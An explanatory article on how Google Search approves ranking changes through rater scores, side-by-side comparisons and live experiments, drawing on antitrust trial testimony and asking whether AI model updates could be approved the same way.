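# How Google Search approves ranking changes with human raters and live experiments, and whether AI model updates can be approved the same way

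## How a ranking change reaches users at Google

Google Search responds to a query with a ranked page of links and other information. Google changes the software that produces this page several thousand times a year, mostly in ways that users never notice. Before releasing a change to everyone, Google has search quality raters assess results with and without it. These raters are contractors whom Google pays to judge results using a public manual, the rater guidelines. Google also tests the change on a small share of real users and records what they do. Experienced staff then weigh the evidence in a launch review, which may be a meeting or a sign-off, and decide whether to release the change to all users.

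AI developers make a similar decision when they issue a model update, a new version of a deployed model that replaces the one people were using. Many people get different answers from one day to the next, and no engineer can tell by inspecting the model whether the answers will be better. The developer can pay people to judge the answers and can measure how users behave. Can developers use these two kinds of evidence to decide which updates to release? Google has relied on both for ranking changes since at least 2008, and an antitrust case has made part of the record public, so Search is a good place to learn how the method works and where it fails.

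### What a ranking change alters

Reading the web after a query arrives would take too long, so a search engine copies pages beforehand, using a program that follows links from one page to the next. From these copies it builds an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the pages on which each word occurs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024), in its opinion in the US government's antitrust case against Google, described how Google narrows these pages down to a few results. The web holds trillions of pages, and Google's index holds hundreds of billions. For each query, Google retrieves the tens of thousands that match, reduces those to several hundred to score in detail, and shows the user the best ten or so.

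The scores come from signals, which are measurable facts about a page, a query or the fit between them. Pandu Nayak, who led Google's search quality team, testified in October 2023 that there are several hundred. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), he listed the words on the page first, then the links between pages, the page's freshness and the searcher's location. NavBoost, an older system, supplies another signal based on which results people clicked for past queries. Google brought neural networks into ranking in 2015, and they provide more signals. The results page also carries advertisements and what Google calls search features, such as maps and fact panels.

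A ranking change is any change to which pages the engine retrieves or how it scores them. It might add a signal, retrain a neural network or give an old system less data. A new colour for the spelling suggestion also changes Search, but it doesn't affect the ranking.

### From an idea to a launch

*Search evaluation at Google* (Huffman, 2008), a post on Google's blog, describes a hypothetical engineer who wants to move every page whose title begins with the letter T up three places. The engineer has found several queries for which this improves the results. Huffman, who ran search evaluation at the time, used the case to explain why Google distrusts hand-picked examples. Any ranking change makes some searches better and others worse, so an engineer can always find a few that improved. Google therefore measures each change on a sample of queries that the engineer did not pick.

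The engineer first tests the change on a query sample, a fixed set of real queries whose results raters have already judged. Nayak described the process under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), using a set of 15,000 queries as his example. The engineer runs the change on the whole set and gets a new list of results for each query. Most of the pages on those lists already have ratings, because a typical change only reorders a few results or brings in a few new ones. Google sends the unrated pages to raters and recomputes the set's IS ("information satisfaction") score, Google's main measure of quality. If the score drops, the engineer can adjust the idea and run it again. This stage needs little or no approval, and Nayak said this is deliberate because Google wants people to experiment.

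In a side-by-side experiment, raters see two sets of results for the same query, one with the change and one without, and say which they prefer and why. Their reasons can help an engineer understand what went wrong, which a drop in the score on a query sample may not show. Nayak said Google runs far fewer of these experiments because raters have to look at every pair afresh.

Google then runs a live experiment, in which it turns the change on for a small percentage of users, usually 0.1% at first, and compares their clicks, repeat queries and abandoned searches with those of a control group, according to *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, Google's public account of the process. This stage is useful because searchers know what they wanted, while raters have to guess, as Nayak conceded in his testimony. He also said that live experiments need more approval than tests on a query sample.

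In the launch review, Google considers the results of all these tests along with matters that neither raters nor users can judge. Google says legal and privacy experts are among the people who review the data, and Nayak said the review also considers computing capacity, delay and the complexity a change would add to the system.

Google usually tests a change on a sample of queries first, which takes only some computing time and perhaps a few new ratings. A bad change in a live experiment gives users worse results, and because Google handles billions of searches a day, even an experiment on 0.1% of them affects millions. Google does not describe this order as a fixed sequence that every change must complete. Huffman wrote that the evaluation team drew up a separate plan for each proposal. For a change to the "related searches" feature, the plan might combine click rates in each country and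 language with raters' opinions of each suggestion.

One unusually well-documented change came in 2017, when Google considered cutting the click history that NavBoost uses from 18 months to 13. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the team ran a test on randomly sampled traffic, a side-by-side experiment and a live experiment. The live experiment used interleaving, which mixes the results of both versions into one list and tracks which version's results get the clicks. The findings went into a launch report, the document that describes a change and its test results for the review. They showed no meaningful difference in quality, and Google approved the cut because the system would have about a third less data to process and could finish faster. Google says publicly that it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people.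 Approving a change that made the engineering easier and the results no worse seems sensible, but Google's actual standard is evidently looser than its published one.

### The yearly counts

Google publishes totals for each kind of test but replaces them when it updates its page, so the older totals have to be found elsewhere. Schwartz reported the 2016 figures in *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*. Sullivan (2020), Google's public liaison for Search, gave the 2019 figures in a blog post, *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*. The 2022 figures come from Olivier (2024), in *Google leak*, an article on the site of Resoneo, an agency that advises websites on search.

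| Year | Search quality tests | Side-by-side experiments | Live experiments | Launches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 130,336 | 18,015 | 9,800 | 1,653 | Schwartz |
| 2019 | 383,605 | 62,937 | over 17,000 | over 3,600 | Sullivan |
| 2022 | 894,660 | 148,038 | 13,280 | 4,725 | Olivier |
| 2023 | 719,326 | 124,942 | 16,871 | 4,781 | Google |

Google's page still listed the 2023 totals in July 2026, and no newer official figures were found. Olivier also mentions 665 launches in 2018, citing trial documents. The table omits that figure because it is hard to reconcile with the 1,653 launches in 2016.

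An acceptance rate calculated by dividing launches by tests depends almost entirely on which kind of test is counted. In the 2023 figures, launches come to 28% of live experiments but only 0.7% of search quality tests. Sullivan comes close to calculating such a rate when he compares 17,000 live experiments with 3,600 launches and concludes that only the best improvements get through.

When the judge asked Nayak what the unit was on a chart of such totals, he answered that each was an individual experiment, and that people run many of them because they are easy to run. An engineer who tries forty settings of one signal adds forty to the total and at most one launch, so none of these columns shows how many separate ideas were tried. The number of launches is also only loosely related to the number of tests. Between 2022 and 2023, the two most recent years, search quality tests fell by a fifth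 while launches rose slightly. Calculating an acceptance rate would require the number of separate proposals that reached the launch review, which Google's published totals do not include.

The launch column combines ranking changes with everything else Google does to the page. Schwartz pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how many of the 1,653 launches in 2016 were interface changes, new features or ranking changes. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site that follows ranking changes closely, judged that ranking changes were a much smaller share than the rest, but it had no figure.

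The counts are better evidence of where Google puts its effort. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of search quality tests grew about five and a half times and side-by-side experiments nearly seven times, while live experiments less than doubled. Google has expanded its testing mainly by collecting more ratings from raters or reusing existing ones.

### The process since 2008

Google first explained its testing to the public at any length in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *Search quality, continued*, Gomes (2008) wrote about the interface and said that Google tried proposed changes on a tiny fraction of users, often running many unsuccessful experiments for each feature it launched. Six weeks later, Huffman described most parts of today's process: trained evaluators in many countries who rate single results or compare whole sets, small live experiments, and statistical samples of queries.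 He reported more than 450 improvements in 2007 and wrote that all had been evaluated. Neither man said who made the final decision.

Huffman also described a mistake that testing prevented. Google was considering using synonyms more aggressively, and the change looked good on an ordinary sample of the affected queries. The team then gave more weight to queries where users would notice the difference most, and found that the change was much too aggressive. In Chinese, it had begun to treat "small" and "big" as synonyms.

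Since then, the ranking system has changed more than the process for testing it. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that for years Google's engineers deliberately wrote ranking functions by hand so that they could trace a failure to its cause. In 2015 they began adding deep neural networks, which are much harder to understand. Google uses the networks' outputs as extra signals among many in a ranking system its engineers still understand, rather than letting the networks determine the whole ranking. The testing process has kept the same basic form but grown. Sullivan put the number of raters at more than 10,000 in 2020, and Nayak put it at about 16,000 in 2023.

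### How outsiders know any of this

Most of the description above comes from Google or from people who work there, and each type of source has its own bias. Google's public pages give the clearest account of the order of the stages and are the only original source for the yearly counts. They are also advertising for the product, and they emphasise rigour and volume while leaving out the thresholds, the close decisions and the launches that Google later regretted. Google also has a regulatory reason to sound open. In February 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority was considering rules to make Google say more about how it ranks results. Google (2026) replied that it already explains its ranking extensively, pointed to the rater guidelines (by then more than 180 pages) and called the proposed duties onerous.

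Google staff also give talks, mostly to people who run websites and worry about losing traffic. In one talk, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, Sullivan said Google ran roughly 700,000 tests in 2023 and makes up to 5,000 launches a year that users typically don't notice. This is reassuring and probably true, but a site owner whose ranking has fallen learns little from it.

Testimony is better evidence because the witness is under oath and cross-examined. But Nayak was Google's witness, and the government was arguing partly that Google's dominance gave it a supply of user clicks that no rival could match. Google therefore had a strong reason to credit its quality to engineering and human raters, while the government had a strong reason to credit the clicks. Even the well-documented NavBoost change is public because it suited Google's case. Google's lawyers put into evidence the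 launch report, which showed that a good deal of click data could be removed without harm. Confidentiality rules kept much of the rest from the public, and Nayak often described a chart to the court but could not read out its numbers.

Trial exhibits are useful because people mostly wrote them for colleagues, not for a court, but lawyers choose which ones to present and quote the lines that help their case. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) built trial slides around a 2020 document about two ways of comparing Google with Microsoft's Bing. In one, Bing's results had been collected without the user's location, which made Google look much better. The government wanted to discredit Google's claim to higher quality, so the slides are no guide to how often such errors occur, but they do show that the way a comparison is set up can bias its result. Another Department of Justice exhibit, partly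 redacted notes of a call with Google engineers, names signals that the company rarely discusses.

Leaked documents are a source of last resort. More than 2,600 internal Google documents became public in May 2024, and search consultants have studied them ever since. Olivier, whose agency has an interest in finding secrets in them, acknowledges that some of the features the documents describe may belong to experiments Google abandoned, and that outsiders cannot tell which.

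## Rater scores on a fixed sample of queries

Anyone can download the rater guidelines, so outsiders can check this part of Google's process better than most. Nayak described them to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia as "our product spec", a document that states what a product should do. Google needs one because no instrument can measure whether a search result is good, and the thousands of people in different countries who judge results will judge alike only if they work from the same definitions. Raters must read the guidelines and take a test on them. Nayak said Google publishes the document to be open about its aims and to show website owners what kind of page it wants to find.

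The guidelines had 160 pages when Nayak testified in 2023. They reached 181 in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025), and the September 11, 2025 edition has 182. That edition was still current in April 2026, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a blogger's review of the changes.

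Most revisions to the rater guidelines are small. In November 2023, Google simplified the Needs Met scale definitions and added advice on short videos and forum pages, but said none of this was a major shift (Google, 2023). The September 2025 edition added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above some results. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that Google called this update minor too. Even a small edit can matter, because Google scores every proposed ranking change against these definitions. Google can also use a revision to correct a failure, as it did in 2017.

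### The two scales

Raters judge a page's Page Quality independently of the query. They work out what the page is for, then judge how well it serves that purpose and how much people can trust it. The rating scale in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) has five main levels, and raters can also choose points between them.

| Page Quality | What the level means |
|---|---|
| Lowest | The page is harmful, deceptive or spam, or someone made it with almost no effort and it adds nothing. |
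| Low | The page has a reasonable purpose but falls short in something important. The author may lack the necessary knowledge, or the title may exaggerate. |
| Medium | The page does its job and nothing about it stands out, or it has strengths and weaknesses that roughly cancel. |
| High | The page does its job well. The content shows effort or skill, and the site or author has a good reputation. |
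| Highest | The content is outstanding and comes from a source that people have very good reason to trust on the topic. |

Raters apply stricter standards to topics where bad information could harm someone's health, finances or safety. Google calls these "Your Money or Your Life" topics and revised their definition in September 2025.

A Needs Met rating depends on the query as well as the result. Raters have to consider what the searcher probably wanted, which is hard when a word has several meanings. Someone who types "mercury" may want the planet or the metal. The January 2025 revision expanded the advice on results that suit only a less likely meaning.

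| Needs Met | What the level means |
|---|---|
| Fails to Meet | The result helps nobody, or almost nobody, who typed the query. |
| Slightly Meets | The result helps a few people. Most would keep looking. |
| Moderately Meets | The result is of some help to many people, or of great help to some. Many would want to see more. |
| Highly Meets | The result is very helpful to most people, though some would want to see others. |
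| Fully Meets | Almost everyone would be satisfied at once and need nothing else. Raters reserve this level for queries with one clear aim, such as the name of a website. |

The query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", from the trial, helps show how the scales differ. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google's older system returned a page about filling prescriptions. After Google added DeepRank, a ranking model that is better at understanding language, the answer came from a US health department page on whether a friend or relative can collect a patient's medicine. Nayak did not give the raters' scores, so the ratings below are invented, as is the forum post.

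| Result | Page Quality | Needs Met |
|---|---|---|
| A guide to filling prescriptions | High | Moderately Meets |
| The health department's page on collecting medicine for someone else | Highest | Highly Meets |
| An anonymous forum post that reads "yes, I do it for my mother" | Low | Moderately Meets |

The guide and the forum post get the same Needs Met rating, the guide because it is trustworthy but doesn't quite answer the question, and the post because it answers the question but gives the reader no reason to believe the answer. Nayak said that good results are relevant and come from reliable sources, and that Google builds the IS score from raters' judgments of both. Google has not disclosed how much relevance it will give up for a more reliable source.

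### From ratings to a score

Google combines the ratings of single results into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into an IS score for the whole sample, on a scale of 0 to 100. It has not published the exact formula, but part of it came out at the trial. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), the slides of an expert witness for the government, describes a version called IS4@5. This version covers the top five positions on the page, including search features and ordinary links. The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.50, the third 0.33, the fourth 0.25 and the fifth 0.20.

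Search researchers have long used a similar published measure called discounted cumulative gain. If *g*ᵢ is the rating of the result in position *i*, the measure for the top *k* results is:

DCG = Σ *g*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), summed from *i* = 1 to *k*

The logarithm makes each position count for less than the one above it, because people read from the top and many stop early. Dividing the sum by the total for five perfect results puts it on a scale of 0 to 100. The table applies both sets of weights to one query with invented ratings.

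| Position | Invented rating | Weight in IS4@5 | Weight in discounted cumulative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Score for the query | | 67 | 62 |

Google's IS4@5 measure gives the top result 44% of the total weight. If a ranking change swaps the top two results, the score falls by about 6.6 points with the IS4@5 weights and by about 3.8 with discounted cumulative gain. Swapping the third and fourth results lowers the IS4@5 score by only about 1 point, and a change that only affects results below the fifth position doesn't alter it.

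### Why Google can run so many tests

Scoring the top five results for 15,000 queries takes 75,000 ratings. Government lawyers asked Nayak about a chart that listed 616,386 experiments in one year. If every experiment had used 15,000 queries and Google had collected new ratings each time, raters would have had to make about 46 billion ratings. Each of 16,000 raters would have had to make nearly 8,000 a day, every day of the year.

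Google avoids this by reusing old ratings, so raters judge only the unrated pages that a change brings in. Suppose a change affects 600 of the 15,000 queries and brings one unrated page into the top five for each. Raters then have 600 pages to judge instead of 75,000. With so little rating work per change, Google can let engineers test freely.

Reusing ratings also makes the comparison more precise. In this invented example, the change raises the scores of the 600 affected queries by 1.5 points on average and leaves the other 14,400 alone. The score for the whole sample rises by:

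600 × 1.5 / 15,000 = 0.06 points

The affected queries won't all improve by the same amount. If their changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the total, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

12 × √600 / 15,000 ≈ 0.02 points

The rise is three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error is this small only because the unaffected queries add no noise. Their results and stored ratings are the same before and after the change. If raters had judged both versions afresh, they would sometimes have rated the same result differently. If that changed the scores of the 14,400 unaffected queries by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would more than double, to about 0.045, and Google could no longer be confident that the change had helped.

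A mistaken rating, however, stays in the archive and affects every later test that uses it. Ratings can also go out of date when the page or the world changes, or when Google rewrites the definitions.

Running many tests on the same sample can also make a useless change look like an improvement. If an engineer tries forty settings of a signal, none of which has any real effect, and the tests have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02 each, the best setting will show a gain of about 0.04 by luck alone. Google could easily catch this by testing the winner on a new set of queries, but neither Nayak's testimony nor Oard's slides show whether it requires that test before a launch.

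### How much is a point worth?

Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it is hard to define what one IS point means, so Google came up with a comparison: removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. The 0.06 gain from the invented change above is about an eighth of that size.

Removing Wikipedia, one of the most useful sites on the web, would lower the score by only half a point for two reasons. The score is an average over all queries, including the many for which Wikipedia never appears near the top. Where it does appear, another page would take its place, and the score would fall only by the difference in quality between them.

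Nayak estimated that Google had led Microsoft's Bing by three to four IS points at various times. Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, measured the lead at 3.92 points, with a margin of error of 0.33. He also retrained six parts of Google's ranking system with less data on users' behaviour, to see how much quality depended on that data. The score changed by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of 0.12. Fox concluded that user data explained only about 3% of Google's lead. Oard disputed this, partly because Fox had left many components unchanged.

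Google also uses IS to set targets. In a plan for 2021, the search quality team had goals for the IS score and for a separate measure of page quality, as well as goals for countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria, where Google expected to gain many new users. Separate goals are sensible because an average can rise even when results for some queries get worse. In the invented example, the gain of 0.06 could come from 400 queries that each improve by 6 points and 200 that each get worse by 7.5. Nayak said in a deposition that staff often look at queries with low scores to find out what Google is missing.

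This kind of score only works for comparing similar products. Google can have raters score Bing because Bing's pages look much like its own. Nayak said Google had also studied how people find information on TikTok but could not compute an IS score for it because the experience is too different.

### The automated platform

Google's engineers run these tests on a shared system that began as a command-line tool for Search. By 2025 it also served YouTube, Google Play and other products, and ran thousands of large experiments a day, according to *Continuous Evaluation* (2025), the abstract of a workshop talk. Jagnik's slides for the talk describe how a test works.

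An engineer chooses a set of queries, from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, which are either taken from anonymised records of real searches or generated artificially by Google. The platform starts new copies of only the servers whose code has changed, and uses the existing public servers for everything else. It then sends each query to the old and new versions. A test of 50,000 queries produces a million results. The platform checks its archive for existing ratings and can send results to a human rater with a questionnaire or to an AI rater with a prompt. It calculates scores for each query and for the whole experiment, and engineers can break down these scores on a dashboard.

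The platform can also keep sending queries until it has found a given number for which the results differ. This is efficient because queries with identical results add nothing to the comparison, but engineers then have to report the outcome carefully. In the invented example, the change raises the average score by 1.5 points on the queries it affects but by only 0.06 on the whole sample. Quoting only the larger number would make the improvement look 25 times as large.

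Some tests start automatically. Jagnik describes regular tests that track quality over time and checks that run before an engineer's new code goes in. The most common of these checks confirms that code not meant to change the results leaves them unchanged. Computing power, not permission, limits how many tests can run. The platform puts tests in a queue, gives priority to the first one each person runs, and stops scheduling more when the public servers have no spare capacity.

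The AI rater is a significant change from October 2023, when a government lawyer asked Nayak whether IS was "always a human metric" and he agreed. By 2025 the platform could use a language model as the judge instead of a person. Jagnik writes that human ratings sometimes cause false alarms in the regular tests and that AI ratings give more trustworthy signals, but provides no figures. This is plausible, since a model with fixed instructions may judge the same page more consistently than a changing group of people. But consistency only reduces random error. A model that wrongly favours long pages could do so in every test, and the tests would not flag it. Jagnik does not say how much Google relies on AI ratings when it decides whether to launch a change.

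### What raters can miss

Raters have to guess why someone typed a query. A government lawyer gave Nayak the example of a person who has hung a 500-pound picture before and wants to hang another. That person can recognise useful advice that a rater may have no idea how to judge. Nayak answered that raters should put themselves in the place of a typical user, who has probably never hung such a picture either and would want the basic steps. He accepted that an expert might find those results disappointing.

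This is a reasonable defence of an average, but sometimes there is no typical user. In 2014, Google staff compared searches on phones and computers for an internal newsletter, which lawyers discussed before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. People who typed "Norton Pub" on a computer wanted the publishing company, while those who typed it on a phone wanted a pub called Norton. Many of the phone users had clicked on a pub in Rochester, New York, but that result was little use to people elsewhere. A rater who sees only the words could easily choose the wrong meaning.

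Google staff also worried that raters had too little time and knowledge. At an internal event in 2019, they gave a presentation on BERT, a language model Google had published the year before. On a slide headed "Rapid progress is straining evaluation", they warned that a system could do extremely well on Google's metrics without impressing users. They pointed out that users may have years of experience with a topic, while raters have a few minutes to understand it. As ranking gets better, further improvements are likely to depend more on details that only a knowledgeable person would notice.

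The lawyer asked whether a system with a high IS score might fail to give users better quality. Nayak said it "might not" translate into better quality, but that it generally seems to. He based this on experiments linking the IS score to how much people use Search, and said the two go together across all users even if some individuals are dissatisfied.

Other internal documents in Oard's slides list more specific weaknesses. In 2018, Google staff noted that raters may not understand technical queries and cannot accurately judge how popular something is. In 2021, they wrote that raters sometimes pay too little attention to how recent a result is, and so undervalue new pages when people want news.

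Stored ratings probably make this last problem worse. In one of Google's examples, people who searched for "nice pictures" normally wanted attractive images, but on the day of an attack in Nice, France, they mainly wanted news and pictures from the city. A rating from the previous week would have favored the wrong result. A fixed sample can also miss a new subject. In April 2020, Ben Gomes, then head of Search, put new query sets and side-by-side comparisons on Covid at the top of his priorities.

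Finally, the page layout raters see can affect their ratings. Fox testified that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments with the mobile version of the page. A phone shows a single column, so a map placed above the links pushes them all down, while a computer has room for it beside them. An internal Google document from August 2020 had the heading "On Desktop, Google is comparable to Bing", which suggests that the lead Fox measured depended partly on the choice of layout. If Google tests a ranking change only on the mobile page, raters can't show whether it helps people at a computer.

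### When Google trains on the ratings

Google tells website owners in its public overview of the guidelines that ratings don't directly affect how a page or site appears in Search. This is true in the sense that a rater cannot push a page down by giving it a low rating. But Google also uses the ratings to train some of the models that rank pages, so raters have more influence than website owners might gather from the word "directly".

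Nayak confirmed this under cross-examination. RankBrain, which Google introduced in 2015, adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 results. Google trains it on records of searches and clicks, then trains it further on IS data. Google does the same with RankEmbed BERT, which can find relevant pages even when they don't contain the words in the query. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies in the antitrust case lists search logs and raters' scores as the two main sources of data for the RankEmbed models. According to Oard, Google even chooses settings for NavBoost, which uses people's past clicks, by looking for the highest IS ratings on a set of queries.

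Google then uses the same measure to judge the systems it has trained this way, which Oard calls "teaching to the test". In the simplest case, a model learns the right answers for particular queries and is then tested on those same queries. Google can prevent this by keeping separate queries for training and testing. But separate queries do not help if raters share a habit, such as undervaluing recent pages. The model learns to rank recent pages lower, and its score goes up when other raters with the same habit judge its results, even though users get older pages.

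In an internal newsletter, Google staff wrote that the DeepRank model seemed able to learn the language understanding and common sense that raters use to "guesstimate relevance". They thought it had far too little capacity to learn everything about the world that shapes what users prefer. Nayak agreed that the passage implied this, but pointed out that newer models of the same type gain such knowledge from training on the web.

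Oard's main concern was the comparison with Bing. Microsoft does not train Bing on Google's ratings, so Google has an advantage when raters score both by Google's definitions. His argument is convincing, but the public slides do not quantify the advantage. When Google compares two versions of its own system, both have usually been trained on its ratings, so much of the advantage should cancel out. It won't cancel out if the proposed change is a new model that fits the ratings more closely than the old one. In that case, a higher IS score is weak evidence that users will be better off, and Google needs evidence that doesn't come from raters.

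Nayak testified four weeks before Oard and did not answer this criticism directly, but some of his testimony is relevant. He said that Google cannot train RankBrain on raters' data alone, so clicks also shape what the model learns. Google also combines these models' outputs with many other signals. Both practices limit how closely a model can fit raters' habits, though neither makes the IS score an independent test. Google was more cautious in its internal advice in 2021 than Nayak was in his testimony. It described the then-current version of IS as "an approximation of user utility" and urged staff to look for real value to users, supported by thorough analysis and other metrics.

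## Side-by-side comparisons and the people who make them

Each rating behind the IS score covers a single result. But searchers see a whole page of results, which can be worse than the results are individually. In side-by-side experiments, raters compare whole pages.

### What the rater sees

According to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short overview of the full manual, an experiment starts with a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches, chosen to represent one kind of search or to test one proposed change. Google assigns a group of raters to compare the results with and without the change.

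Each task also gives the user's location. Google's overview uses the query "batman", typed in Anaheim, California, where almost nobody is looking for the Turkish city of that name. A rater who represents people in Turkey might interpret the query differently.

Suppose someone searches for "Bank of America" on a phone. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that people who do this are probably looking for a cash machine, while people at a computer probably want online banking. On a phone, Google might therefore put a map of cash machines first and the bank's home page second. If an engineer proposes reversing that order, the rater sees the two versions next to each other. Many side-by-side experiments, in search and elsewhere, use a seven-point scale from "left is much better" through "about the same" to "right is much better". If the version with the map first is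 on the left, the rater might choose "left is better" and write that someone searching on a phone is probably out and needs cash.

Google asks raters which results they prefer, but tells them to set aside their personal opinions and represent people in their area. Their answers are therefore predictions about what other people would prefer.

### What separate ratings leave out

Repetition is the easiest problem to demonstrate. Here are two invented pages of results for "turkey recipe", scored with the IS4@5 weights.

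| Position | Page A | Rating | Page B | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roast turkey recipe | 80 | Roast turkey recipe | 80 |
| 2 | Nearly the same recipe | 80 | Recipe for a small oven | 80 |
| 3 | Nearly the same recipe | 80 | Recipe for a smoked turkey | 80 |
| 4 | Nearly the same recipe | 80 | Guide to thawing times | 60 |
| 5 | Nearly the same recipe | 80 | Video on carving | 60 |
| Score for the query | | 80 | | 76 |

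Page A wins by four points because each of its recipes is good when judged alone. Most cooks would get more from page B, and a rater who saw both pages would probably notice this within seconds. Google could subtract points for repetition, but someone would first have to think of the problem and decide how many to subtract.

The IS score depends on the order of results only when their ratings differ. If raters rate the map and the bank's home page as equally useful, swapping them leaves the score unchanged, even though people on phones would be worse off.

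Layout is even harder to judge from separate ratings because different systems produce the parts of the page. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that web results get one kind of score and search features another, and that a system called Tangram (formerly Tetris) combines the two on the page. In a 2017 document that Oard showed the court, Google staff noted that for many queries web results make up only a small fraction of the page. A change to the layout can therefore matter more to the searcher than a change to the links.

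The written reasons can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. If several raters complain that the map shows the wrong city, the engineer has found a bug. But an engineer who reads the reasons after seeing the result may be tempted to discard votes from raters who "misunderstood" the query, and to look for misunderstandings only among votes against the change. The rules for discarding votes therefore need to be set in advance.

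### Why Google runs fewer of them

In 2023 Google ran about one side-by-side experiment for every six search quality tests, mainly because raters must judge every pair from scratch. An engineer who tries forty settings of a signal can score them all with one archive of page ratings. Comparing each setting with the current version takes forty side-by-side experiments, and comparing the settings with one another takes 780 more.

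Each experiment also takes a lot of work. In a hypothetical experiment where five raters judge each of 300 queries and spend three minutes on each comparison, they need 75 hours in total. An engineer would therefore normally save this kind of test for a version that has already done well on a query sample.

### From preferences to a verdict

Suppose raters in an experiment on 300 queries prefer the new results for 72 queries and the old results for 48, and see no difference for the other 180. A simple way to judge such a result is the sign test. It ignores the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give such an uneven split. For *n* queries with a preference, of which the new version wins *w* (more than half), the probability is:

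P = 2 × Σ C(*n*, *k*) / 2ⁿ, summed from *k* = *w* to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* queries from *n*, and the 2 at the front accounts for an equally uneven split in the other direction. With 72 wins out of 120, P is a little under 4%. Researchers often treat a result with P below 5% as unlikely to be chance. Google has not published its threshold.

The ties still matter when deciding whether the change is worth making. The new version wins 60% of the queries on which raters had a preference, but its net gain is only 24 of 300 queries, or 8%.

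The sign test also counts slight and strong preferences equally. Suppose the 72 wins are all "slightly better", worth 1 point each, and the 48 losses are all "worse", worth 2 points each. The new version then gains 72 points and loses 96. It wins the sign test but does more harm than good, if a "worse" really matters twice as much as a "slightly better". Averaging the points would show this, but the average depends on that assumption, so it makes sense to look at both the average and the sign test.

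Another mistake is to count every rater's vote as separate evidence. Raters who judge the same query see the same two pages, so if one page has an obvious fault, they will probably all notice it. If five raters judge each of the 120 queries and split in the same proportion, the votes are 360 to 240. A fair coin would almost never give such an uneven split in 600 tosses, but the experiment still covers only 120 queries with a preference. The safest test counts each query once.

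Detecting small improvements takes far more queries. If people prefer the new version in 55% of the cases where they have a preference, an experiment needs about 780 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% threshold. With the same share of ties as above, that means nearly 2,000 queries. Engineers can save some work by choosing only queries where the two versions return different results. Even so, a side-by-side experiment on a few hundred queries is much better at finding a visible problem than at confirming a slight gain.

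### Why the sides must be shuffled

Suppose the change makes results neither better nor worse, but unsure raters pick the page on the left 60% of the time. If the new version is always on the left, its expected result over 120 queries is 72 wins and 48 losses, the same result that looked convincing above. Randomly choosing which version goes on the left for each query removes the problem, because the raters' habit then helps both versions about equally.

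Raters also should not know which version is new, since they may assume that a company's latest work is an improvement. A brand name can also bias them. Hiding the names is easy when both pages come from Google, but a full page from Bing is recognizable even without its logo. Google's public overview of the rating process mentions neither precaution, though both are standard in experiments of this kind.

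### Trying again until raters approve

Shuffling doesn't help if a company can repeat the test until it passes. In 2012, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission wrote a report on how Google treated competing websites, and parts of it became public years later. According to MarTech's *FTC Report*, Google listed comparison-shopping sites that competed with its shopping service and pushed them out of the top ten results. People in Google's tests disliked the new results. Google adjusted its algorithm at least four times and changed the ranking criteria before the feedback became "slightly positive".

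International Business Times' *Google Search Results* quotes a footnote in which the commission's staff identify the testers as raters. Google first wanted to demote all comparison-shopping sites, but after the raters gave negative feedback, it adopted a version it called a "diversity" algorithm.

Raters objected to a crude change and Google replaced it with a milder one, which is arguably how testing should improve a product. But repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely, as they do for an engineer who tries many settings of a signal. If raters are indifferent to five successive versions, and each test has a 2.5% chance of a falsely favourable result, the chance that at least one version passes is about 12%. The real figure is impossible to calculate because the criteria changed along the way. A final test with new queries, new raters and criteria fixed beforehand would have settled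 whether the last version was any better.

But that test could not have settled the commission's concern. Raters judge whether results are useful to the person searching, and a useful page can still be unfair to the businesses missing from it.

### Google and Bing, compared in two ways

The clearest public example of a comparison going wrong is in UPX0220, a July 2020 document in which Google's staff tried to explain why two comparison methods had produced such different results. The government used the document at the trial to question Google's lead over Bing.

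| Method | What raters saw from Google | What raters saw from Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Full-page scrape | Results chosen using the searcher's location | Results chosen without the searcher's location |
| Live links side by side | Results chosen using the location, shown as plain links | Results chosen using the location, with a map and listings |

A scrape is a copy of a page made by a program. The missing location favoured Google, since a search engine without someone's location can't reliably show nearby pizza restaurants. According to the passage Oard quoted, both engines had the location in the second method, but Google's page lacked the features that its real users would have seen, which presumably helped Bing.

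Raters may have judged well both times, but they were looking at pages that one of the two search engines would not have shown to ordinary users. Hiring more raters would have made each result more precise but not more accurate. A sign test would not have revealed the problem either, because it only measures how likely an uneven split is to occur by chance. Google's staff found the problem because they had used two methods and the results disagreed. With only the scrape, they would have seen a large lead over Bing and had little reason to question it.

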